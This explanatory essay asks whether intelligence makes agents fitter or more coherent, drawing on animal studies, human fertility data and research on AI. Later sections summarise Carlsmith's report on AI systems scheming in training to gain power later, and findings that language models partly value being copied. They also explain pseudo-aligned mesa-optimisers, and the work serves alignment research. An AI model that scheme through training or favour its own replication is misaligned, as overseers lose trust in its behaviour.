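Intelligence helps an agent find better ways to satisfy the drives it already has. A forager who can work out where deer will be at dusk eats more meat than one who waits for them to pass. Her skill raises her fitness as long as eating better leads to more surviving children. Intelligence also helps when conditions change. If the deer disappear, she can learn to fish within a season, whereas selection would need many generations to produce an instinct for fishing.

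An intelligent agent may understand reproduction well enough to have a concept of fitness, and so notice when a drive has stopped leading to descendants. This knowledge brings it closer to fitness only if it wants descendants. An agent that doesn't want them can use the same knowledge to avoid having any.

Invention often moves an agent further from fitness, because it creates ways to satisfy a drive without the effect the drive used to have. *A lot of people want kids*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that the gap between what people care about and reproductive fitness will probably widen as technology offers new ways to satisfy their desires. This forecast assumes that selection won't change the desires first.

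Intelligent agents can also reconsider what they want, which could bring them closer to fitness or take them further from it. One woman may decide that she wanted a large family only because her parents expected it, while another may decide that grandchildren matter more to her than her career.

In most animals, selection has shaped drives and intelligence together. Heylighen argues that organisms' values become more abstract and long-term as their intelligence increases, from bacteria, which swim towards food and away from poison, to humans. If so, comparing species won't tell us what happens when intelligence increases and drives stay the same. Recent human history is closer to that case, because our knowledge has grown much faster than our genes have changed.

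### Choosing from more options

A simple model shows how better means and new options can pull against each other. Suppose that each option has a true value, V, which is its effect on the agent's fitness. The agent chooses the option with the highest score on a proxy, U, such as how much it expects to enjoy the result:

U = V + E

Here E is the error, the part of the score unrelated to fitness. We can represent greater intelligence by letting the agent consider more options.

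Suppose V and E are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since they vary equally, an option's true value is on average half its score. The best of 10 options has an average score of 2.18, so its average true value is 1.09. The best of 1,000 has an average score of 4.58 and an average true value of 2.29. Considering a hundred times as many options therefore roughly doubles the gain in fitness.

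An agent that chose by true value would average 1.54 with 10 options and 3.24 with 1,000. The agent that follows the proxy gets about 71 per cent of this in both cases, but its shortfall grows from 0.45 to 0.95. Greater intelligence therefore makes it fitter but leaves it further from the best it could have done.

The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose they follow a standard Cauchy distribution, in which about 3 per cent of errors are above 10, while true values still almost never exceed 4. The option with the highest score is then usually one with a huge error. Its average true value is about 0.41 with 10 options, 0.06 with 100 and 0.006 with 1,000. As the number of options grows, the agent likes its choice more, but with 1,000 options that choice is hardly better for its fitness than a random one.

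A male jewel beetle that meets a beer bottle has come across an option with a very large error. People can also manufacture such options, and have a reason to when others will pay for them. But the errors can probably only get so large. If happiness has a limited range, as Rayo and Becker suggest, nothing can feel a thousand times better than a good meal.

Intelligence might also reduce the error, depending on what causes the error. A frog that snaps at pellets because it mistakes them for food would benefit from better judgement. In the model, halving the standard deviation of the error raises the average true value of the option that looks best out of 10 from 1.09 to 1.38. But if the error comes from wanting something other than fitness, as when someone drinks diet cola for the taste, understanding the situation better doesn't remove it.

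### Animals bred to learn

Researchers can test what additional intelligence does for an animal by breeding for it. Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues did this with guppies. A guppy's brain can be weighed only after the fish is killed, so they first let each pair produce at least two broods. According to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, they then bred separately from the offspring of the parents with the largest and smallest brains for their body length. They kept three lines of each kind, each starting from 75 pairs.

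*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the lines differed in relative brain size by 9 per cent after two generations, and *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a difference of 13.6 per cent in the fourth generation. Large-brained females did better on a learning task. Other biologists questioned whether this result showed that larger brains improve learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*.

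Yet the large-brained guppies had fewer offspring. Brains use a lot of energy, and a fish in a tank with regular meals and no predators has few chances to benefit from being clever. When researchers exposed guppies to predators, larger brains helped females but not males survive, according to *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*. Males from the large-brained lines also had more pronounced sexual traits, which could have cancelled out the benefit of a larger brain by making the males easier for predators to see.

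Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for their ability to learn. Flies could lay their eggs on either of two foods, one of which contained quinine, a bitter chemical. Hours later, the researchers offered both foods without quinine and favoured the offspring of flies that still avoided the one that had been bitter. They repeated this for 51 generations, and from about the fifteenth the flies were clearly better at learning which food to avoid.

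Mery and Kawecki also found that larvae from these lines competed less well when food was scarce. *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete* lists breeding for associative learning among the experiments that have made fruit flies worse competitors. In 2008, Burger and colleagues reported that flies bred for learning had lifespans about 15 per cent shorter than those of other flies.

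The disadvantage isn't always so large. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitoid wasps that were bred to learn quickly. They lived as long as other wasps and were as fertile, but their learning gradually declined once the researchers stopped selecting for it, which suggests that fast learning had some small disadvantage.

These experiments suggest that selection could give wild animals more learning ability than they have, but probably hasn't because the drawbacks often outweigh the benefits. They don't show whether intelligence changes what an animal pursues. A guppy with a larger brain and fewer offspring may have the same goals as other guppies but less energy left to produce eggs.

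### Learning in the wild

Intelligence should help most in unfamiliar surroundings. Daniel Sol and his colleagues tested this in 2005 using records of more than 600 releases of birds by people outside the birds' native range. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. They were also more likely to invent new ways of feeding, which seemed to explain their success. This is good evidence that flexible behaviour can partly substitute for slow adaptation by selection, although the study measured whether populations survived, not how close any bird came to its best choice.

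Most studies that compare individuals of the same species also find that better learners fare better. Grasshoppers that learned well grew faster, according to *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence*, a paper on why individual animals differ consistently in behaviour. Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018) list several other examples in *The quick are the dead*. Striped mice that escaped quickly from mazes were more likely to survive to the breeding season, and female Australian magpies that did well on a set of four tasks had greater reproductive success. But male spotted bowerbirds' performance on six tasks was unrelated to their mating success.

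Madden and colleagues' own experiment went against the trend. They raised pheasants from hatching and taught them which wells in a board contained mealworms. In one year the reward depended on a well's position, and in the other on the colour around it. They then reversed the rule and measured how quickly each bird's choices improved. They released the birds at ten weeks old and recorded which ones survived to four months.

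Among the 154 pheasants with complete records, those that were slow to adjust to the reversal were more likely to survive. Learning the original rule quickly was associated with better survival in heavy birds but worse survival in light ones. The birds that were slow to adjust had also explored less as chicks. Pheasants that wandered away from the release pen left a reliable supply of food and met more predators, so birds that stuck to old habits may have survived better because they stayed near the pen.

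Survival to four months is an incomplete measure of lifetime reproduction, and hand-reared pheasants with a permanent food supply are an unusual population. But the result fits the idea that flexibility helps an animal when its old behaviour has stopped working, and can harm it when that behaviour still works.

### Intelligence test scores and children

For more than a century, most studies found that people with higher intelligence test scores had fewer children. Many of these studies relied on surveys or school classes, which often miss people with very low scores. *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967* (Kolk and Barclay, 2019) avoided this problem by using military records. Sweden required young men to take a test when they were called up, usually between the ages of 18 and 20. The study linked the results for 779,146 men to official records of their children.

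Men in the lowest of nine score groups had 1.41 children on average, while those in groups above the median had between 1.87 and 1.89. The main reason was childlessness, which was about twice as common in the lowest group as among men with median scores. Another 2 per cent of men attended but did not take the test, probably because of a disability in most cases, and they averaged one child.

The age at which children are counted greatly affects such comparisons. Fathers in the lowest-scoring group had their first child at 27.6 on average, and those in the highest-scoring group at 31. If Kolk and Barclay had counted only children born before the men turned 30, they would have found the opposite pattern, with low scorers having about twice as many children as the highest scorers. Some older studies made the mistake of counting too early.

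Kolk and Barclay also compared full brothers, which removes differences between families, such as the parents' income. The relationship between scores and number of children became stronger. Men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.56 fewer children than men with median scores, and men in the highest-scoring group had 0.09 more.

The same pattern holds in Norway. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, studied 953,692 men born between 1950 and 1981 and found that men with higher cognitive ability scores had more children throughout the period, even as family size fell. If children had exactly their fathers' scores, the average among men who had finished having children would have risen by about half an IQ point in one generation. They warn against treating this as a forecast, because children don't inherit their fathers' scores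 exactly and their scores also depend on their mothers.

Genetic data from Iceland suggest the opposite. In 2017, Augustine Kong and his colleagues calculated a genetic score for 109,120 Icelanders from variants associated with longer education. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, and the effect was stronger in women. Bratsberg and Rogeberg report that this selection would lower IQ by 0.3 points per decade, whereas their own calculation gives a rise of about 0.17.

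Both results may be right. The Scandinavian studies cover only men, and *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* cites research from several countries finding that more educated men tend to have more children and more educated women fewer. The Icelandic score also reflects any genetic tendency that keeps people in education, which may include patience or ambition as well as intelligence.

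The difference between the sexes may have an economic explanation. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, explain that higher potential earnings make children more affordable but also increase the income a parent gives up to spend time raising them. A parent who could earn £60,000 a year gives up three times as much by staying at home for a year as one who could earn £20,000. Where mothers do most of the childcare, women lose most of this income, so the same ability could lead a man to have more children and a woman to have fewer.

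### Education and what people want

Education makes all of these results harder to interpret, because intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, which can delay their first child. Part of the relationship between intelligence and fertility may therefore be an effect of education. Kolk and Barclay compared people with the same level of education. They found much the same relationship within each level as in the whole population, and concluded that education did not explain it.

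Bratsberg and Rogeberg caution that comparing people with the same education can create a misleading relationship between intelligence and fertility. Suppose that half of a population is intelligent, half is ambitious, and the two traits are unrelated. Anyone with at least one of the traits goes to university. Ambitious people have one child each and everyone else has two, while intelligence has no effect. In the whole population, intelligent and less intelligent people both average 1.5 children. But less intelligent graduates are all ambitious, since they wouldn't have got in otherwise, so they average one child. Only half of the intelligent graduates are ambitious, so they average 1.5. Looking only at graduates therefore makes intelligence seem to increase fertility.

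The Swedish result also appears in the whole population and when brothers are compared with each other, so it doesn't depend on such comparisons. But brothers can differ in health, which could affect both their test scores and their chances of finding a partner.

Even a purely causal effect of intelligence on fertility would not show what people aim at. A man with a low intelligence score may badly want children but never find a partner, and a man with a high score may have two because his wife wanted them. Kolk and Barclay suggest that intelligence helps men get the status and resources that attract partners, and so have the two or three children that most people want. If they are right, more intelligent men are better able to satisfy an existing desire for a family of modest size.

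The Swedish data supports this reading. Average fertility hardly changes above the median score, and it never reaches two children. If more intelligent men were better at maximising their fitness, the most intelligent should have far more children than that.

### Long selection on people who understand fitness

Human drives evolved when nobody knew about genes. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, uses an analogy about what might happen if selection continued for a very long time now that people do know. We are to imagine that technology stays at its present level and ask which kind of people would eventually dominate. Carlsmith considers three outcomes:

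1. People value inclusive fitness, or the selection of their genes, for its own sake.
2. People value something very closely correlated with it, such as having as many children as possible, but never try to maximise fitness itself.
3. People have other long-term goals and maximise their fitness in order to gain power for their values later.

Carlsmith points out that many people already value having children and a flourishing family line, so selection could produce either of the first two outcomes by strengthening existing motives.

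The argument for the third outcome is that many different goals would lead to it. A religion, nation or political movement could give its members a reason to have ten children without any of them needing to care about genes. Ordinary values may also develop easily into ambitious ones. Carlsmith gives the example of people who start out wanting to help those around them and end up trying to improve the very long-term future. Carlsmith finds it plausible that ideological groups with long-term goals would come to dominate, and says many of the groups that have come closest to maximising their reproduction seem to be of this kind.

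But a movement's values spread through large families only if enough of the children keep them. Suppose each couple in a movement has six children, and 60 per cent of the children stay and do the same. The movement then grows by a factor of 1.8 per generation and is more than 350 times as large after ten. If only 30 per cent stay, it shrinks by a tenth each generation. The children who leave still carry their parents' genes, so selection could favour whatever inherited traits made the parents want large families even while the movement died out.

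The thought experiment also holds technology fixed. If contraception never changed, selection could adjust the old drives to it, so this assumption seems to favour people who want many children over people who want to maximise fitness. If technology kept changing, understanding fitness and caring about it, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else, would be a greater advantage.

Carlsmith has no firm view about which outcome is most likely, and warns that the analogy omits or distorts a good deal. Selection acts on genomes, which build brains that learn values, and those values also spread through culture.

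Some of these people would be hard to tell apart by their behaviour. Someone who valued fitness for its own sake and someone who wanted descendants to serve a cause might both raise ten children and encourage them to do the same. But if the movement behind the cause could win more followers by converting its neighbours' children, it would have less reason to ask its members for large families, while a person who valued fitness itself would still want one.

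## Does greater intelligence make an agent pursue any one goal more consistently?

Someone who raises ten children for the sake of a movement has to keep believing in it for decades. Many people's aims are less steady. A man may save for a house all week, gamble the money away on Saturday and regret it on Sunday. The relevant property is coherence, the degree to which an agent's behaviour fits one stable, consistent set of preferences. If intelligence made agents more coherent, a very intelligent agent would pursue some goal single-mindedly, whatever that goal was.

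### Money pumps

The usual reason for expecting intelligent agents to be coherent is that others can exploit incoherent preferences. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay 10p to swap a drink for one she likes better. She starts with tea. She pays a trader 10p to swap the tea for cocoa, another 10p to swap the cocoa for coffee, and another 10p to swap the coffee for tea. She now has tea again and is 30p poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent intelligent enough to notice this would presumably change its preferences until nobody could exploit them.

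Her preferences violate transitivity, the condition that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent that satisfies transitivity and three other conditions chooses as if it gave every outcome a number, called a utility, and picked the option with the highest average utility. One of the other conditions is completeness, which means that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good.

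*There are no coherence theorems* objects that this result doesn't show that agents who break the conditions will lose anything. In a later discussion, *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, a critic of the argument accepts the narrower claim that an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive must maximise expected utility or risk ending up with less than it could have had.

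Completeness is harder to defend. Suppose a graduate can't rank a career in music against one in law, and adding £100 to either doesn't change that. She might swap music plus £100 for law, then swap law for music alone, and so lose £100. But she can avoid this loss without ranking the two careers if she refuses any option worse than one she has already given up.

The same rule protects the tea drinker without giving her a consistent ranking. After swapping her tea for cocoa, she refuses the coffee because she likes it less than the tea she gave up. She has paid 10p for a drink she prefers to tea even at that price. If she never meets the trader, her circular tastes cost her nothing. The argument gives an agent a reason to avoid particular losses, which is weaker than a reason to have one overall goal.

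### Animals that choose inconsistently

Natural selection could penalise circular choices, since an animal that wasted food through them should leave fewer offspring. But selection doesn't favour consistency for its own sake. The biologist Alex Kacelnik separated three meanings of "rational". Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that someone reasons well from their beliefs. Economists mean that someone's choices are consistent with one another. In the biological sense, an animal is rational if its behaviour maximises its inclusive fitness in the conditions in which it evolved. A couple who think carefully, decide not to have children and never change their minds may be rational in the first two senses but not in the third.

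Besides transitivity, economists usually require that a preference between two options stay the same when a third appears, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. A diner who prefers fish to steak shouldn't switch to steak on hearing that the restaurant also has chicken.

Hummingbirds seem to break this rule. Melissa Bateson, Susan Healy and Andrew Hurly offered wild rufous hummingbirds two kinds of artificial flower that differed in the amount and sweetness of their nectar. When the researchers added a third, poorer kind, the birds' preference between the first two changed. Jarvis and colleagues (2026) report in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment* that free-ranging animals changed their choices even in response to food they couldn't get.

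Hunger may explain some of these results. An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but a bird has to learn about them by trying them. A bird that has spent time at poor flowers may be hungrier, which can give it good reason to choose differently. Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this with starlings in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004). Adding a poor option changed the birds' choices when it also changed how hungry they were, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the difference in hunger.

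Organisms without brains can also choose inconsistently. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, gave a single-celled slime mould foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which it avoids. Its preferences were transitive, but adding a third food changed its choice between the other two. Fruit flies, however, can choose consistently. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that males ranked females from different genetic lines in a single transitive order, and that choosing by this ranking gave them more offspring.

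### When a circle is the best choice

Inconsistent choices can be the best ones. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that an animal that gets as much food as possible can violate both of the economists' conditions. According to BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational*, this happens because options may appear or vanish later.

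A simplified example shows how. A monkey eats nuts, figs and berries:

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut | 12 units | 6 minutes | Rare |
| Fig | 6 units | 2 minutes | Constant where figs grow |
| Berries | 4 units | 1 minute | Rare |

If the monkey finds nuts and berries together, whichever it leaves is gone by the time it has finished eating.

Where there are nuts and figs, the monkey should eat figs, because six minutes of eating them yields 18 units. Where there are figs and berries, it should take any berries it finds, since they yield 4 units a minute and figs only 3. Where there are nuts and berries but no figs, it should take the nut, which has 8 more units than the berries. Choosing berries would save five minutes, but that time is worth at most 3 units on average if food turns up only once every 20 minutes.

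So the monkey maximises its energy per minute even though it prefers figs to nuts, nuts to berries and berries to figs. A trader would struggle to exploit these preferences, because if he brought a steady supply of figs, the monkey would stop preferring nuts to berries. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares this kind of problem to that of a developer who renovates one house at a time. Which house she should buy depends on how long each would keep her busy and on what else is for sale.

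An animal can also lose food in an experiment by following a rule that would work well in the wild. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) gave starlings a choice between two options. The one less likely to produce food gave an immediate signal of whether food was coming. The starlings strongly preferred it, although they couldn't use the information and got less food.

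In the wild, such information could be valuable. Suppose a hawk takes two minutes to find prey and ten to chase it. It catches half the prey of one kind, but can't tell how a chase will end, so it eats once every 24 minutes. It can catch only a fifth of another kind, but knows at once which animals will escape. If it doesn't chase those, it eats once every 20 minutes.

*Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) discusses both kinds of explanation: researchers may have misjudged what is best for the animal, or a poor choice may be a side effect of a rule that usually does well. Either could be true of the hummingbirds, since showing that inconsistency can be optimal doesn't show that theirs is. These studies give no sign that consistency rises steadily with intelligence, since people sometimes fail the test of transitivity that a slime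 mould passes.

### Asking people to rank a crow and a corporation

A more direct approach is to compare the intelligence and coherence of many different agents. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tried this with 14 acquaintances who had or were studying for PhDs and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them together listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organisations and AI models. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

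One set of raters judged how intelligent various living creatures, organisations and AI models were, and another set judged how coherent they were. Within each of these three categories, the entities rated more intelligent were rated less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that a superintelligent AI is unlikely to pursue a single mistaken goal relentlessly, and that people should worry less about this danger.

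Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot, because it collected subjective judgements from a small group with similar backgrounds. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. They had to judge both how well a single fixed goal explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A sea anemone could score highly on both simply because it does so little. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that crows might be as coherent as anemones but seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions. He also allowed that sufficiently intelligent agents might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent.

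At the same estimated intelligence, his raters judged living creatures far more coherent than AI models. He wondered whether this was because selection preserves extra intelligence only in animals that use it to raise their fitness. The guppies with larger brains had fewer offspring, so selection would probably remove such brains in similar conditions, which fits his idea about selection. But selection for useful intelligence need not produce one consistent goal, as the monkey shows. Animals and computer programs are also so hard to compare that the difference in ratings may mean little.

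### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Sohl-Dickstein later worked on a study that replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models, AI systems that generate text, the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains when we average over many attempts, and variance measures how much the attempts differ. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

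Suppose a clock is four minutes fast on average, with a standard deviation of three minutes. Its mean squared error is 16 + 9 = 25, of which variance makes up 36 per cent. After a repair, it is one minute fast on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes, so its error is 1 + 4 = 5, and variance makes up 80 per cent. The clock is much more accurate but more "incoherent" by this measure, because the repair reduced the bias more than the variance.

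Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available in the summer of 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since harder questions also take longer, the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still had more variable errors, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the variation, because a model may go on longer when an attempt has already gone wrong. When the researchers increased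 the amount of reasoning models were allowed, variance's share of the error fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, but size had no consistent effect on how incoherent those errors were. On easy questions the larger models' remaining errors were less variable, while on the hardest ones variance made up a larger share of the error as size increased, though that trend was noisy. The researchers' summary on the Alignment Science Blog describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

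Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They interpret this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Averaging several answers made errors more consistent, because averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to a tenth of that of a single answer. But an agent can't always do this. It can't average ten attempts at sending an email, for example, because each attempt would send another email.

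### Does variable behaviour mean an unstable goal?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper's measure of incoherence is a poor guide to how models pursue goals. A model that made almost no errors could still count as highly incoherent if those errors varied, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as highly coherent. The critique also argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that failing through lack of ability is different from aiming at the wrong thing.

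The objection seems right. A burglar who tries the front door, then a window, then the cellar wants to get into the house throughout. If he sometimes fails because he slips and sometimes because he sets off an alarm, his failures vary too. We would need to know whether he still wanted to get in, and we may not be able to learn that from a record of his failures.

A reply below the critique, apparently from the researchers, accepts that the word "coherence" caused confusion and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. It also agrees that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems.

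The study is still some evidence about what failures will look like, which matters because running a model again may fix mistakes that vary but won't fix consistent ones. But Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks were not seriously misspecified. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias, or consistent error, to dominate, because a more capable model would also learn the wrong objective better. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how consistently a capable system would pursue a mistaken goal it had learned in training.

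### Rankings that grow more consistent

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked directly for stable preferences in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, swapping the order of the options.

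They then looked for circular preferences like the tea drinker's. An agent that chose by tossing coins would produce one in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The more capable models produced far fewer, and the largest produced them in less than 1 per cent of sets. Even that rate could still allow many money pumps, because 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million sets of three, and 1 per cent of those is 207,000.

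The researchers also gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², and fitted these numbers to the choices. On their model, the probability of choosing x over y is

P = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve. If x's average utility is one unit higher and each variance is 0.5, a language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

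This is better evidence about preferences than variation in exam answers, but it can still mislead. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent, although it is following a rule unrelated to the outcomes. Consistency may also be easier to achieve than it seems. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences resemble one another, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. A model that had only learned which outcomes people generally prefer could produce a consistent ranking that had little effect on its behaviour.

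Tests on newer models also found consistent rankings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Size seemed to matter little, as Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.6 per cent, slightly more than the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. But the study also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

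Other tests give less support to the idea of a single ranking. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1, but most of the openly available models favoured the first option in a list. Like the slime mould, the models also broke the rule about irrelevant alternatives. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), one set of Llama 4's judgements about moral violations was transitive in one order of presentation but not in the other.

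*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines whether such lapses are just noise. Suppose a language model chooses X over Y 70 per cent of the time and Y over Z 80 per cent of the time. If it had a single ranking with equal noise on every option, it would choose X over Z at least 80 per cent of the time. Nearly all the language models broke this rule more often than chance would explain. The finding doesn't directly refute Mazeika and colleagues' model, which allows some outcomes more noise than others and so can also break the rule. But it suggests that a language model may switch between several rankings.

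*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) uses a different test, checking whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved version of A to B. Even the most capable models often failed, and the paper found no sign that more capable models are more coherent, although models did better when they had time to reason.

A model's stated preferences may also differ from its choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that the size of this difference depends on how researchers ask. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. The models had recognisable preferences, such as choosing the short version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. Larger models seem to have more consistent stated preferences than the small models of a few years ago, but these results don't show that models keep getting closer to a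 single goal as they become more capable.

### Less consistent but more effective

An agent can become less consistent and still get more done. Sohl-Dickstein suggested calculating an agent's effective capability by multiplying its total capability by the fraction it applies coherently. For example, a hypothetical agent with a capability of 10 that uses 90 per cent of it coherently has an effective capability of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that uses only half of it coherently has an effective capability of 50. A fall in coherence therefore doesn't by itself make an agent less powerful or less dangerous.

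One commenter on the "Hot Mess" critique said that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable. Its departments may duplicate work or undermine each other, which a few people in one room would notice and stop. The commenter distinguished how well an agent coordinates its parts, relative to what it could achieve, from how much it can coordinate at all. A growing company may get worse in the first sense and much better in the second.

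Long tasks do require some consistency. If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right and can't correct mistakes, it completes a task of 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Developers who want AI systems to do long projects therefore have a reason to make them more reliable. But an agent can be reliable at each project without all its projects serving one goal, just as a good builder can work for clients with different aims.

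### Consistent about what?

Even perfect consistency would not determine which goal an agent pursues. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing language models for coherence, but warns that a model could pass every test and still have terrible beliefs and values.

The tea drinker can escape the money pump by reversing any one of her three preferences. Which one she reverses determines whether she ranks tea, coffee or cocoa first. The same is true of goals that matter more for fitness. A woman might prefer a career to children, children to living abroad, and living abroad to a career. If she thought it over and made her preferences consistent, children could end up first or last.

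Mazeika and colleagues looked for something like inclusive fitness in language models. They described outcomes in which an AI is copied or succeeded by similar systems, and scored each outcome by multiplying relatedness by reproductive benefit, much like rb in Hamilton's rule. The models' utilities correlated moderately with these scores, and the correlation exceeded 50 per cent for some models. A correlation of 50 per cent accounts for a quarter of the variation in utility, and the researchers call this part of their work preliminary. A model might also rate such an outcome highly for another reason, such as expecting more copies of a helpful assistant to help more people.

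Becoming more consistent could reduce a person's fitness. If a woman settled on ranking children below all her other goals, she would be less likely to have one on impulse.

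## Does human evolution show that trained AI systems will miss their intended goals?

Developers usually intend an AI system to have a particular goal, such as giving people accurate and harmless answers. They can't program that goal in directly, so they train the system, and it may end up consistently pursuing something else. Several writers on AI risk treat human evolution as a precedent, since natural selection favoured reproduction for a very long time, yet produced people who use contraception. How good a precedent it is depends partly on how AI training works.

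### How gradient descent trains a network

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights, of which a large language model has billions. Training usually starts from random weights. A number called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. An algorithm called gradient descent works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

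new w = w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

Here w is a weight and η sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by it. It should turn 2 into 6, but w starts at 2, so the output is 4. The squared-error loss is then 4, and its slope with respect to w is −8. With a learning rate η of 0.05, the first step raises w to 2.4 and the output to 4.8, and the loss falls to 1.44. After another step, w is 2.64 and the loss is about 0.52.

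Language models first learn in this way to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which a score called the reward replaces the correct answer and the algorithm makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. At both stages, the score depends only on the network's outputs. Two internal processes that would produce the same outputs throughout training would therefore receive the same scores, although gradient descent may reach one more easily than the other.

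### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced much of the vocabulary for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser that searches for good weights. The criterion it uses to select among possible systems, such as low loss or high reward, is called the base objective.

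A trained network might be an optimiser too. For example, a network trained to play a game might learn to predict the results of several moves and pick the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its objective the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training.

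They also define a system's behavioural objective as what it appears, from its behaviour, to be optimising. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Even a brick has one in a trivial sense, because any behaviour can be described as optimising for that same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits many objectives unless we make assumptions about how the system chooses.

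Hubinger and colleagues illustrate how these objectives can differ with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. The developers then put the agent in mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. If it learned to seek red things, it will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned because its objective matches the base objective on past data but not in all new situations.

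The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Developers also face an outer alignment problem, because the base objective may not capture what they want. If they reward the agent for reaching doors when they want it to find the exit, it could learn the base objective perfectly and still fail to find the exit.

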